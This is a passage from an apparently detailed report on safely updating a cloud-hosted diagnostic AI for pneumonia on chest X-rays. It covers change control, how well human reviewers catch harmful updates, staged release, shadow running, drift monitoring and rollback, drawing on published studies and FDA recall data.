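At the highest threshold, the AI would miss about six more of every 100 patients with pneumothorax than at the lowest, even though its weights and AUROC would be the same. If the maker changes the threshold, that is a design change that needs approval under ISO 13485. If a hospital can change it in a settings menu, the maker's approver may never know, so the maker should limit the available range and log every change.

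Changes to preprocessing, the preparation of an image before the model receives it, are easier to overlook. An engineer might replace the program that resizes images because it is slow or has a security flaw. The new program could produce slightly different pixels, and therefore different scores, while the model's checksum still matches. To catch this, the maker can run a fixed set of images through the whole service before every software release and send the release to the review gate if any score changes by more than a set amount.

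The maker has less control over scanner software, which hospitals and scanner manufacturers update on their own schedules. Scanner software caused the surge in recalls in the earlier breast-screening example. Image files usually record the scanner's software version, so the pneumonia service could detect an unfamiliar version and hold back its results until someone had checked them. But a routine scanner update could then leave a hospital without the service for days. Requiring hospitals to give notice of updates would be less disruptive, but this would work only if the radiology department knew about them in advance.

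Some device makers build their product on another company's general model, and changes to that model may be the hardest to control. The US quality-system rule doesn't apply to companies that make only components, and its definition of a component includes software. The device maker therefore remains responsible for a model it didn't train and may not be able to inspect. Where applicable, ISO 13485 requires a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its product meets the agreed specification. But a supplier may not realise that a small improvement for its other customers has changed how the model describes a faint shadow on an X-ray.

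The safest arrangement is for the maker to run its own copy of the supplier's model, because nobody else can then replace it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the contract should fix the version and state how long it will be available. When the supplier retires that version, the maker has to treat the replacement as a new candidate. The maker may also need to file a new submission, because a PCCP may not cover the switch.

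## Whether human reviewers catch harmful updates

Nobody appears to have measured how often human reviewers stop a harmful retrained diagnostic model before release. Searches of PubMed and the main preprint archive for computer science found no trial, audit or developer's report with such a figure. Research on approval rules usually doesn't involve human reviewers. Sunaryono's rule cut the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement to 1.7% or less, but software made every decision. Arguments for and against human review therefore rely on evidence from related tasks.

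### A mammography AI in Moscow

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to direct evidence. It follows a commercial product, Celsus Mammography, through five versions while a Moscow health centre tested it for use in the city's clinics. Two of the researchers work for the product's maker.

A radiologist first tried the software on four examinations and found that it lacked a required "for research purposes only" label and marked findings in colour, which is hard to see on monochrome mammography screens. After the maker fixed both faults, the centre ran the model on 100 examinations, half of them with signs of disease. The AUROC was 0.73, below the required 0.81, and sensitivity was 62%, compared with the 72% the maker had claimed. The maker spent a month improving the model, and the next version,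 with an AUROC of exactly 0.81, went into the clinics.

Testing before release held back a weak model in this study. The radiologist found the display faults, and the 100-case test revealed the poor accuracy. The study can't show how many harmful versions were approved, because nobody checked the approved versions on a larger test set. The centre also seems to have used the same 100 examinations each time, so some of the later improvement may come from repeated use of the test.

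The pass mark was fixed, so a new version could pass even if it was worse than the old one in some way. Between the fourth and fifth tests, sensitivity fell from 92% to 85% while specificity rose from 78% to 93%. With about 50 sick patients in the test, the drop in sensitivity amounts to three or four more missed cases and could be due to chance.

The centre also had an expert radiologist score a random sample of the live results every month. The score fell in months 15 and 16. The researchers attribute this to a change of expert in month 15, but the maker installed its fourth update in the same month, so either the new expert may have been stricter or the model may have got worse. The centre could have found out which by asking both experts to score the same sample.

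### The study that would answer the question

A direct test of human reviewers would need a collection of retrained models, some harmful and some not. Makers could supply real failures from their archives, and researchers could damage other models on purpose, for instance by corrupting the labels from one hospital. The researchers would determine which models were harmful by using a test set much larger than the one in the review file. The collection should include many harmful models that pass the maker's automated test, because only a person could stop those.

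Review teams would then receive the usual files and deadlines, without knowing how many of the models were harmful. The researchers would count the harmful and harmless models that each team stopped, and compare these counts with those from the automated test alone. If the true catch rate were 60%, it would take about 90 reviews of harmful models to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Those reviews should come from many teams, since 90 reviews by one team would mostly measure how well that team catches harmful models.

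### Planted errors in radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy departments have run tests of this kind on their own reviewers. A medical physicist checks each treatment plan before treatment, and most plans are fine, so the job resembles approving updates. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists to review 20 prostate cancer plans produced by an automated system. The researchers had deliberately given five of the plans a wrong dose, too narrow a safety margin around the target, or both.

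The physicists never objected to a correct dose. They caught 80% of the wrong doses according to the paper's summary, although its detailed counts suggest about 70%. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct margins. In ten of the plans, the target's label stated whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference. The physicists' experience, which ranged from three months to ten years, made no difference either.

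Three of the five physicists caught all the wrong margins and the other two caught none, an average of 60%. A department that knew only the average wouldn't realise that catching an error depended on which physicist was on duty.

Detection also changes when reviewers know they are being tested. Talcott, Lincoln and colleagues (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, slipped plans with simulated errors into the routine meetings where doctors review one another's cases. The doctors missed 45% of the errors, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, which adds that the time spent on a plan and its place in the meeting may have affected detection. Doctors caught 33% of the errors in the first five weeks and 73% in the last four, as more of them became aware of the study. Most of the errors were in palliative cases,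 which the doctors may have reviewed less strictly.

A reviewer can notice a fault and still let it through. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists checked CT scans with planted errors. Four responded correctly to every error. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud and clearly understood the danger, but got distracted and approved every scan. A manufacturer can guard against this with a release system that blocks approval until someone has resolved each recorded objection.

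A written directive gave these reviewers the correct dose and margin, an advantage that an update reviewer lacks. The fault in an update may also be a pattern across hundreds of patients that no single image reveals. But an update reviewer may have days to look for it and a statistician to help.

### When the machine's answer is wrong

A review file usually opens with the automated test's result, which may influence reviewers through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

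| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that no real product made these suggestions. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

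A later study with a real product found a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so its false alarms did no similar harm. The study was a small pilot, and every reader did the unaided round first. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that makers prioritise avoiding misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

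If radiologists behaved like the readers in this study, they would be much less likely to find a case once the model had missed it. A clinical reviewer who assumes that radiologists would find those patients anyway could therefore underestimate how serious a candidate update's new misses are.

Other recent studies give a more mixed picture:

- In Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.
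- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23% when the AI marked a false aneurysm. The rate for very experienced readers was 63% both times.
- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.
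- In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI instead of a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

Experience helps in some of these tasks but doesn't reliably protect anyone. It is unknown how far the results apply to an approver who opens a file marked "all criteria passed". The NHS readers were diagnosing patients and spent about half a minute on each case, while an approver has more time and is supposed to look for reasons to refuse the update.

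### Explanations and patterns in the errors

Some software explains a model's answer by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it, which could in principle show a reviewer that a candidate model relies on the wrong features. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, published in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients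 over 80.

Human review is meant to catch models like the biased one in this experiment. However, each clinician saw only three of its predictions and was diagnosing patients rather than reviewing the model. A reviewer with a table of the model's results by age might have spotted the bias quickly, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on explanations than against review.

Later work on explanations is no more encouraging. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

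Reading a model's mistakes and looking for a pattern is closer to what update reviewers do. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to recognise an object. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model often got wrong, and the researchers tested the model on other photographs that fitted each description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

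When students looked at a random selection of errors, 35% of their descriptions of what was wrong were correct. Programs that grouped similar errors raised this to 49% or 73%, depending on the program. The three students who saw the same group all agreed on what was wrong in only a quarter of cases. A description that fitted nearly every picture in the group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few of them.

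Radiologists know far more about chest X-rays than these students knew about the model, but they can make the same mistake. Suppose a clinician reads the 60 newly missed pneumonias, notices that 20 lie behind the heart, and suspects that the candidate is weak there. If a third of all pneumonias in the test set lie behind the heart, the candidate has no special weakness in that area. Testing the suspicion requires counting the patients the candidate got right as well as those it missed.

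### Approval boards in other industries

According to *Streamlining change approval* by DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, its 2019 research found no evidence that more formal review by people outside a team was associated with fewer failed software changes. Outside approval slowed teams down, so they released larger batches of changes less often, which was associated with more failures.

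These are correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way because, as the same guide notes, organisations often add approvals after their systems become unstable. The guide also recommends review by colleagues who know the work, backed by automated tests. It objects to approvers who are too remote to understand a change. A maker of diagnostic AI needs an approver who is free to refuse an update and also able to understand the file.

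Bad updates are also harder to notice in diagnostic AI than in other software. A failed software change often causes an outage that staff notice within hours, but a pneumonia model could miss 30 more patients a day without causing one. Its maker therefore has less reason to skip the review and rely on spotting trouble afterwards.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined how banks and other financial firms approved technology changes in 2019. The firms' approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes in the review, and some boards had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator wondered whether the boards were acting more as "flight control" than as a safeguard. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident,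 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A board that approves most changes may still be effective. If 5% of changes are harmful, a perfect board approves the other 95%. The FCA reported that firms with strong governance and risk management had more successful changes, though good governance involves much more than an approval board. Judging a board requires knowing which of the changes it approved were harmful.

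### Why reviewers miss things

Harmful updates may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people searching images miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. If the maker proposes two updates a year and 5% of proposed updates are harmful, a reviewer would see a harmful one about once in ten years, and by then may be approving updates out of habit.

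Harmful updates are also harder to catch when there is more to review. Abou Mrad and colleagues observe that clinicians can't review AI-written medical text as fast as software produces it. A maker that retrained its model every night would produce 365 review files a year, and no clinician could read the images behind all of them.

A hurried or bored reviewer can still produce a complete record. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians rated the safety of AI-written answers to medical questions. One gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers and flagged none of them as cut off, while the other two flagged 17 and 19. This physician also called 88% of the answers unsafe, after calling 6% unsafe in another set. The researchers excluded these ratings, but they could do so only because they had other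 physicians' ratings for comparison. Most makers have one clinical reviewer, so they can't make that comparison.

The most basic problem is that reviewers often see only the automated test's results. If the file gives overall sensitivity but no separate figure for portable X-ray machines, even a careful reviewer will mostly confirm the arithmetic and will miss a loss of sensitivity confined to those machines, as the test did.

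### What people can question

A reviewer can ask whether an automated test measures the right thing. The test compares a candidate model's outputs with the recorded labels, so it can't detect that radiologists copied some of those labels from the old model, or that a hospital has started using the pneumonia service on children, whom the maker never included. Engineers can automate checks for both problems, but only after somebody has thought of them.

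A reviewer can also distrust a result that looks too good. In Sunaryono's data, large gains were rarely due to luck, as 4% or fewer of the accepted updates with a validation gain of more than two points brought no real improvement. However, that study kept its final test data strictly separate. Sunaryono cites a survey that found information leaking between training and test data in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields. So if a candidate's sensitivity jumps from 90% to 98%, the reviewer should check whether some patients are in both the training set and the test set.

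There is some evidence that people find faults that automated graders miss. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested chatbots that advise people caring for relatives. Two medical trainees read 60 conversations without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. The judge had found 30 of them appropriate throughout, but both trainees found a failure in five of those 30. People can also correct false alarms. In the study with the excluded physician, an AI judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while most of the physicians agreed with that verdict for only 6.7%.

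Both examples involve written advice, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The holds that FDA staff placed on applications for diagnostic software, partly over performance tests, are more like reviewing updates to diagnostic AI. Together, these examples suggest that reviewers help most when they examine how a result was produced, and that they need the underlying cases to do so.

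### A worked example with 200 candidates

Suppose makers propose 200 updates, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the harmful updates and wrongly stop 5% of the other 190. With no other check, the reviewers would stop 6 harmful updates and 9.5 good ones on average, and let 4 harmful ones through. The harmful share of released updates would fall from 5% to 2.2%. The review is worthwhile if releasing a harmful update does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as holding back a good one (9.5/6).

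In practice, candidate updates go through an automated test first. In this example, the test catches 8 of the 10 harmful candidates and, for simplicity, never stops a good one.

| Checks | Harmful candidates released | Good candidates stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewers only | 4 | 9.5 |
| Test only | 2 | 0 |
| Test and reviewers, with unrelated misses | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Test and reviewers, who miss everything the test misses | 2 | 9.5 |
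| Test and reviewers, who catch everything the test misses | 0 | 9.5 |

In the last three rows, the reviewers have the same 60% catch rate, but they catch anywhere from none to all of the harmful updates that the test missed. If they rely on the same scores as the test, all six of their catches may be among the eight that the test has already stopped. The makers then pay for the review and lose 9.5 good updates, but release as many harmful ones as they would have without it.

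Even if their misses are unrelated, the reviewers stop about eight good candidates for each extra harmful one (9.5/1.2). That may still be worthwhile, because a maker can usually fix or retest a good candidate within weeks, while a harmful one could affect patients at sixty hospitals. Reviewers as strict as the three physicists who checked margins would catch all the harmful candidates but also stop about 122 of the 190 good ones.

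### Measuring reviewers and helping them do better

A manufacturer can't tell from routine reviews what share of harmful updates its reviewers catch, because harmful updates are too rare and many of those approved are never found to be harmful. It has to create test updates that it already knows are harmful or safe.

| Measure | How the maker can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant harmful candidates and count how many the reviewers stop |
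| False-stop rate | Include candidates known to be safe and count how many they stop |
| Added catches | Plant faults that the automated test passes |
| Agreement | Give one file to two reviewers who don't confer |
| Follow-through | Check whether someone resolved each objection before release |

Planting faults in updates, also called seeding, is the best available way to test whether reviewers catch harmful ones. For the pneumonia service, an engineer could corrupt the labels from one make of scanner, put 50 test patients into the training set, or raise the decision threshold without recording the change. A technical block must keep the faulty model from reaching hospitals if a reviewer approves it by mistake.

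A maker that plants only a few faults can estimate reviewers' catch rate only roughly. If reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. If they catch 30 of 50, it runs from 46% to 72%. With two real updates a year, planting enough faults in the normal workflow would take far too long, so the maker would have to run separate exercises. Medical physicists already have a model for such exercises. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*, a report by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues for their professional association, recommends simulated errors because a physicist may check several plans before coming across a serious problem.

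Exercises probably overstate how well reviewers catch faults, since reviewers know there is something to find. Planting faults in real work partly avoids this problem and may also keep reviewers alert, though the rise from 33% to 73% in the chart-round study is only weak evidence that it does. But reviewers can learn to look for the kinds of fault that the maker plants. One of the two physicists who had ignored margins began to flag them once the subject came up. A maker should vary the faults and count false stops every time, so that nobody can score well by objecting to everything.

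In a blinded second review, another person judges the file without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of harmful candidate updates and either can stop a release, together they catch 84%. They also stop 9.75% of good candidates, nearly twice the 5% that one reviewer would stop. Of the ten possible pairs among the five physicists, one would have missed every error. The other nine include someone who checked margins, but each would have objected to at least 37% of the correct cases.

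A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes, so two radiologists reading the same summary may add little to each other. It would make more sense for one to start from the images and the other from the data records. Hiding the automated verdict until both have written down an opinion should also reduce automation bias, though nobody seems to have tested this on model updates. The two medical trainees disagreed on 13 of their 60 conversations, and in an update review each such disagreement would be worth discussing.

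Forced case reading requires the reviewer to open a set of images and record a finding for each before the system accepts an approval. This addresses the problem of reviewers who see only scores. The set should include cases the candidate passed as well as its known errors because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, an independent review has to measure the errors hidden among passing results.

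Reviewers can open an image without looking at it, as the physician with the repeated comments showed. The maker can mix in a few images with an obvious problem, such as one that cuts off half the chest, and check whether the reviewer mentions it. This test detects inattention but not a lack of skill. Which images they review matters more than how many, because a random set could easily include no example of a rare fault.

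Some checks shouldn't depend on people. After the margin study, Court and colleagues discussed remedies with the physicists and ranked safe default settings and immediate alerts above training and written warnings. For an update, software can confirm the model's checksum, compare the threshold with the approved one and search for patients in both the training and test sets. This leaves the reviewer more time to examine the labels, the patients the new version newly misses and any unexplained gain.

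## Releasing the update, watching it and going back

Some harmful updates will pass both the automated test and the reviewers, so the maker should release an approved version gradually. The maker of the pneumonia service could run the new version hidden from clinicians for two weeks, then give it to three hospitals, then fifteen, and finally all sixty. At each stage the maker needs to be able to notice harm and quickly restore the old version.

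### Shadow running

During shadow running, the servers pass every live image to both models but show clinicians only the old model's result. This tests parts of the service that a stored test set can bypass, such as the conversion of images from each hospital's scanners. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software that began with shadow running, and the findings informed the software's settings and safety documents. That was a first installation, but the method also works for an update.

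The simplest way to compare two versions is to measure how often each flags people, which doesn't require diagnoses. When Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of tuberculosis software on the same X-rays with the same threshold, the older version flagged 58% of people and the newer one 79%. A shadow run of a few hundred images would have revealed a difference that large.

Other harmful changes barely affect the totals. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography product, on 117,709 past screening examinations from Norway. The product scores each examination from 1 to 10. The share with the top score hardly moved, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, but some cancers lost their top score:

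| Cancers | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Gained it | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Diagnosed later, within two years (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version was better overall, but 24 later cancers lost the top score that the old version had given them. Both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal in 20 of these cases, so the old version's score might have been the only warning. The researchers could count these cases because they knew what had happened to the women. A maker that ran the new version in shadow for two weeks would see which scores had changed but would not yet know which women had cancer.

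Shadow running also can't show how clinicians will respond to the new results. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that shadow running can test accuracy, reliability and speed on incoming cases but can't directly establish whether the software saves pathologists time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found that methods varied and cites another review that found no formal guidance. The maker therefore has to decide how long the run will last and which differences will stop the release.

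### Three hospitals first

Releasing an update to a few hospitals first limits the harm it could cause while the maker waits for confirmed diagnoses. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 85%, and diagnoses take 30 days to arrive. During that time, it would cause about 900 extra missed cases at 60 hospitals, but only about 45 at three.

The first three hospitals should differ in their equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, which covered 498 systems in the UK, found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. It didn't measure how these differences affect AI, but *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* measured the effect of a scanner software update on AI for breast ultrasound. After the update, AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another,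 but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third. A retrained model could therefore respond to a hospital's scanner software differently from the model it replaces.

If sensitivity falls equally at hospitals using the new version and those still using the old one, a change in the patients is a more likely cause than the update. The Moscow mammography centre had no group still using the old version when a new expert and a new software version arrived in the same month, so it couldn't tell which had lowered the scores.

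### Version labels, notices and the right to refuse

Every result should be stored with the model version and threshold that produced it, both in the patient's record and in the maker's log. If three hospitals use a faulty version for 30 days and it produces about 9,000 results, the maker can then find those images, run the previous version on them and send each hospital a list of the patients whose results would have been different.

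Users should receive a notice before the release that explains what they need to change. Codlin and colleagues report that developers of tuberculosis software have given users little guidance on what changes between versions, and warn that programmes may keep their old thresholds and overwhelm their laboratories. A useful notice for the pneumonia service would state the new threshold, the expected change in the number of flagged patients, any group for which the model has become less accurate, and how to report a problem.

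Hospitals also need time to object. A hospital can often postpone an update to software on its own computers, but the maker of a cloud service may replace the model overnight, and a hospital that distrusts the new version can only stop using the service. The maker could keep the old version available for, say, 90 days to any hospital that asks. This costs money and leaves some patients with a model that may be worse, so the maker might reasonably refuse when the old version has a dangerous fault. But a hospital with unusual patients may have good reason to test the new version itself before switching.

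### What the cloud makes easier and more dangerous

A cloud service makes careful release easier. The maker can send one image to two models, change the version for three hospitals without visiting them, and return to the old version within minutes. It can also pool results from every hospital, which makes a widespread fault easier to detect. But because the maker controls the service centrally, one mistake can reach every hospital at once.

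The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, shows the danger, although it didn't involve diagnostic AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. A bug in its automated checker had let the file pass. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the main program but not this kind of file. CrowdStrike later introduced staged release for these files and gave customers more control over them.

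Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Similarly, rolling back a diagnostic AI doesn't bring back patients whom a hospital has already sent home.

### Watching inputs, outputs and diagnoses

After release, the maker can monitor the images that arrive, the scores that the model produces, or the diagnoses that doctors later confirm.

| What the maker watches | When a change shows | Main weakness |
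|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness or patients' ages | Within hours or days | Many changes are harmless, and a new definition of the disease leaves the images unchanged |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Within hours or days | New misses and new false alarms can cancel out |
| Confirmed diagnoses | After days, months or years | Labels are expensive, and few patients have the disease |

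Only confirmed diagnoses measure accuracy directly. Changes in inputs and outputs are reasons to investigate, and they matter because they appear sooner.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and ran them through two public models. One monitor tracked each model's internal description of an image, which is the set of numbers it computes just before its answer, and another tracked the outputs. Each monitor compared 200 new images with 200 reference images, then shuffled the two groups together 999 times to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

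The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the altered sets and the output monitor for 52%. The researchers also changed the internal descriptions in six ways that left every output the same and so would not have changed any patient's result. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six changes and the output monitor for none.

The internal monitor could also miss harmful changes. In a further test with two other models, the researchers shifted all the scores by a fixed amount. The output monitor detected the four larger shifts, which made the scores less accurate, while the internal monitor detected none of the six. A maker that can run both monitors should therefore do so, but treat their alarms differently. It might check the scanners after an internal alarm alone and pause the release after an output alarm. The image changes were artificial, and the two main models were weak,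 with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, so the detection rates may not apply to a commercial product.

### Missed changes and false alarms

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The model's average AUROC across 14 findings stayed almost flat when the new disease appeared, so a maker that watched only this figure would have missed the change. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs did detect it, but late.

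In a simulation that raised the proportion of men, the detector needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase to raise an alarm, and with 500 images it never did. One hospital in the pneumonia service sends 100 images a day, so it would need 40 days to supply 4,000. All sixty hospitals together supply that many in less than a day.

However, pooling can hide a problem at a single hospital. If a scanner update tripled the share of patients flagged at one hospital, from 18% to 54%, the share across the service would rise only from 18% to 18.6%. The maker therefore also has to watch each hospital separately, which requires more tests and produces more false alarms. On unaltered images, the monitors in the study by Badea and colleagues gave false alarms 3% to 7% of the time. At 5%, daily checks at sixty hospitals would produce about three false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

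Makers can require stronger evidence before a monitor raises an alarm, but they then detect problems later. *KAISEN* (2026) used 48 deliberately introduced changes and windows of 1,200 patients to test a monitor for models that predict patients' risks.

| Alarm threshold | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 1,800 patients | 10 windows |
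| High | 38 | 3,400 patients | 52 windows |

At a middle setting, the monitor detected 40 changes after an average of about 3,000 patients and gave 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A threshold that suits one hospital may therefore be too strict or too loose for another, and the maker should check it against each hospital's past data.

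Non-medical data show the same trade-off. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five common detectors on a dataset about adults' incomes. One widely used measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 records. Correcting for repeated tests reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect.

These detectors compare groups of images, so they can miss a single corrupted image that leads to a confident wrong answer. Guan and colleagues distinguish such sudden failures from gradual drift. To catch them, a maker needs to check each image separately. It can also catch changes that nobody submitted for review by running its fixed set of check images through the live service every day, not only before a software release.

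### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to confirm

Suppose a different service reads 500 scans a day, and 1% of them show the disease. That is five sick patients a day. The maker wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of sick patients needed is approximately:

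n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

With 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 69 sick patients, or 14 days of scans. Smaller falls take much longer to detect. The table compares this service with the pneumonia service, which sees 30 sick patients a day at its first three hospitals and 600 a day at all sixty.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Sick patients needed | Days at 5 a day | Days at 30 a day | Days at 600 a day |
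|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 14 | 3 | Under 1 |
| 85% | 253 | 51 | 9 | Under 1 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 295 | 50 | 3 |

The maker also has to allow for the time doctors take to confirm each diagnosis. If that is 30 days, the service with 500 scans a day detects the fall to 80% after about 44 days. By then it has missed about 22 more patients than it would have without the fall. For breast screening the wait can be two years, because some missed cancers are found only then.

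These figures also assume that somebody finds the patients the model missed. A maker that confirms diagnoses only for flagged patients can measure false alarms but not sensitivity. If specificity is 90%, about 446 scans a day go unflagged, and before the fall in sensitivity about one in 900 of them shows the disease. Re-reading all the unflagged scans from 14 days would take about 200 hours at two minutes each.

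Clinicians can report errors sooner than this. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a commentary with no new data, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors are uniquely placed to notice subtle failures and need an easy way to report them during routine work. A radiologist could well notice that the software keeps flagging pacemakers, but a small fall in sensitivity is much harder to see one image at a time.

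### Deciding when to go back

The maker should decide before release which results would trigger a rollback, because the people who worked on an update will find reasons to wait. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging a change by its speed, size, cause and impact, with preset thresholds for a warning and for action. Size could mean a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error, or the number of patients whose treatment would differ. A sudden, large change in software that diagnoses or prioritises patients may justify suspending the software at once, while a slow, small one may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The review gives an expert group's consensus, not results from a trial of these thresholds.

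For the first three hospitals in the pneumonia service, the criteria might look like this:

| Measure | Investigate | Return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged in a week, compared with the share expected from the shadow run | Differs by more than 2 points | Differs by more than 4 points |
| Sensitivity over 30 days of confirmed diagnoses | Below 88% | Below 86% |
| Images that receive no result | More than 1% in a day | More than 5% in a day |

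These numbers are illustrative, but a maker can calculate how often chance alone would trigger them. The three hospitals send 2,100 images a week, of which about 18% are flagged. Even if nothing had changed, the weekly flagged share would differ from 18% by more than 2 percentage points about once a year, which is a tolerable rate for investigations. According to the review, an unexpected improvement also deserves investigation, because a sudden rise in sensitivity could mean that hospitals have changed how they record the disease.

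One named person on each shift should have the authority to order a rollback without calling a meeting. An unnecessary rollback usually causes a delay of a few weeks, while leaving a harmful version in place could lead to missed diagnoses. The maker should also rehearse rollbacks to find problems in advance, since an old model may no longer work with a new image format.

A rollback won't help if the update didn't cause the problem. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has really fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or equipment, and then reviewing how doctors assign diagnoses. If the maker keeps the old model running in shadow after the release, it can do part of this investigation immediately by comparing the two models. If both start flagging twice as many patients on the same day, a scanner update is a more likely cause than the new weights, and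 the old model would do no better.

### What recalls reveal about updates

Under US rules, a recall can mean either withdrawing a product or fixing one already in use, if the FDA judges that the product breaks the law. Rolling back an update can therefore count as a recall even though nobody returns anything to the maker.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 events were still unresolved. The total of 182 overstates the number of separate faults, because a fault that affected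 three devices could count three times.

Few recalls of AI devices list a software change as the cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls. Makers attributed 68 to software design, four to a change in software design and three to poor control of software changes, while 37 were still under investigation. Updates may have caused more than those seven recalls, because makers could also class a fault introduced by an update as "software design".

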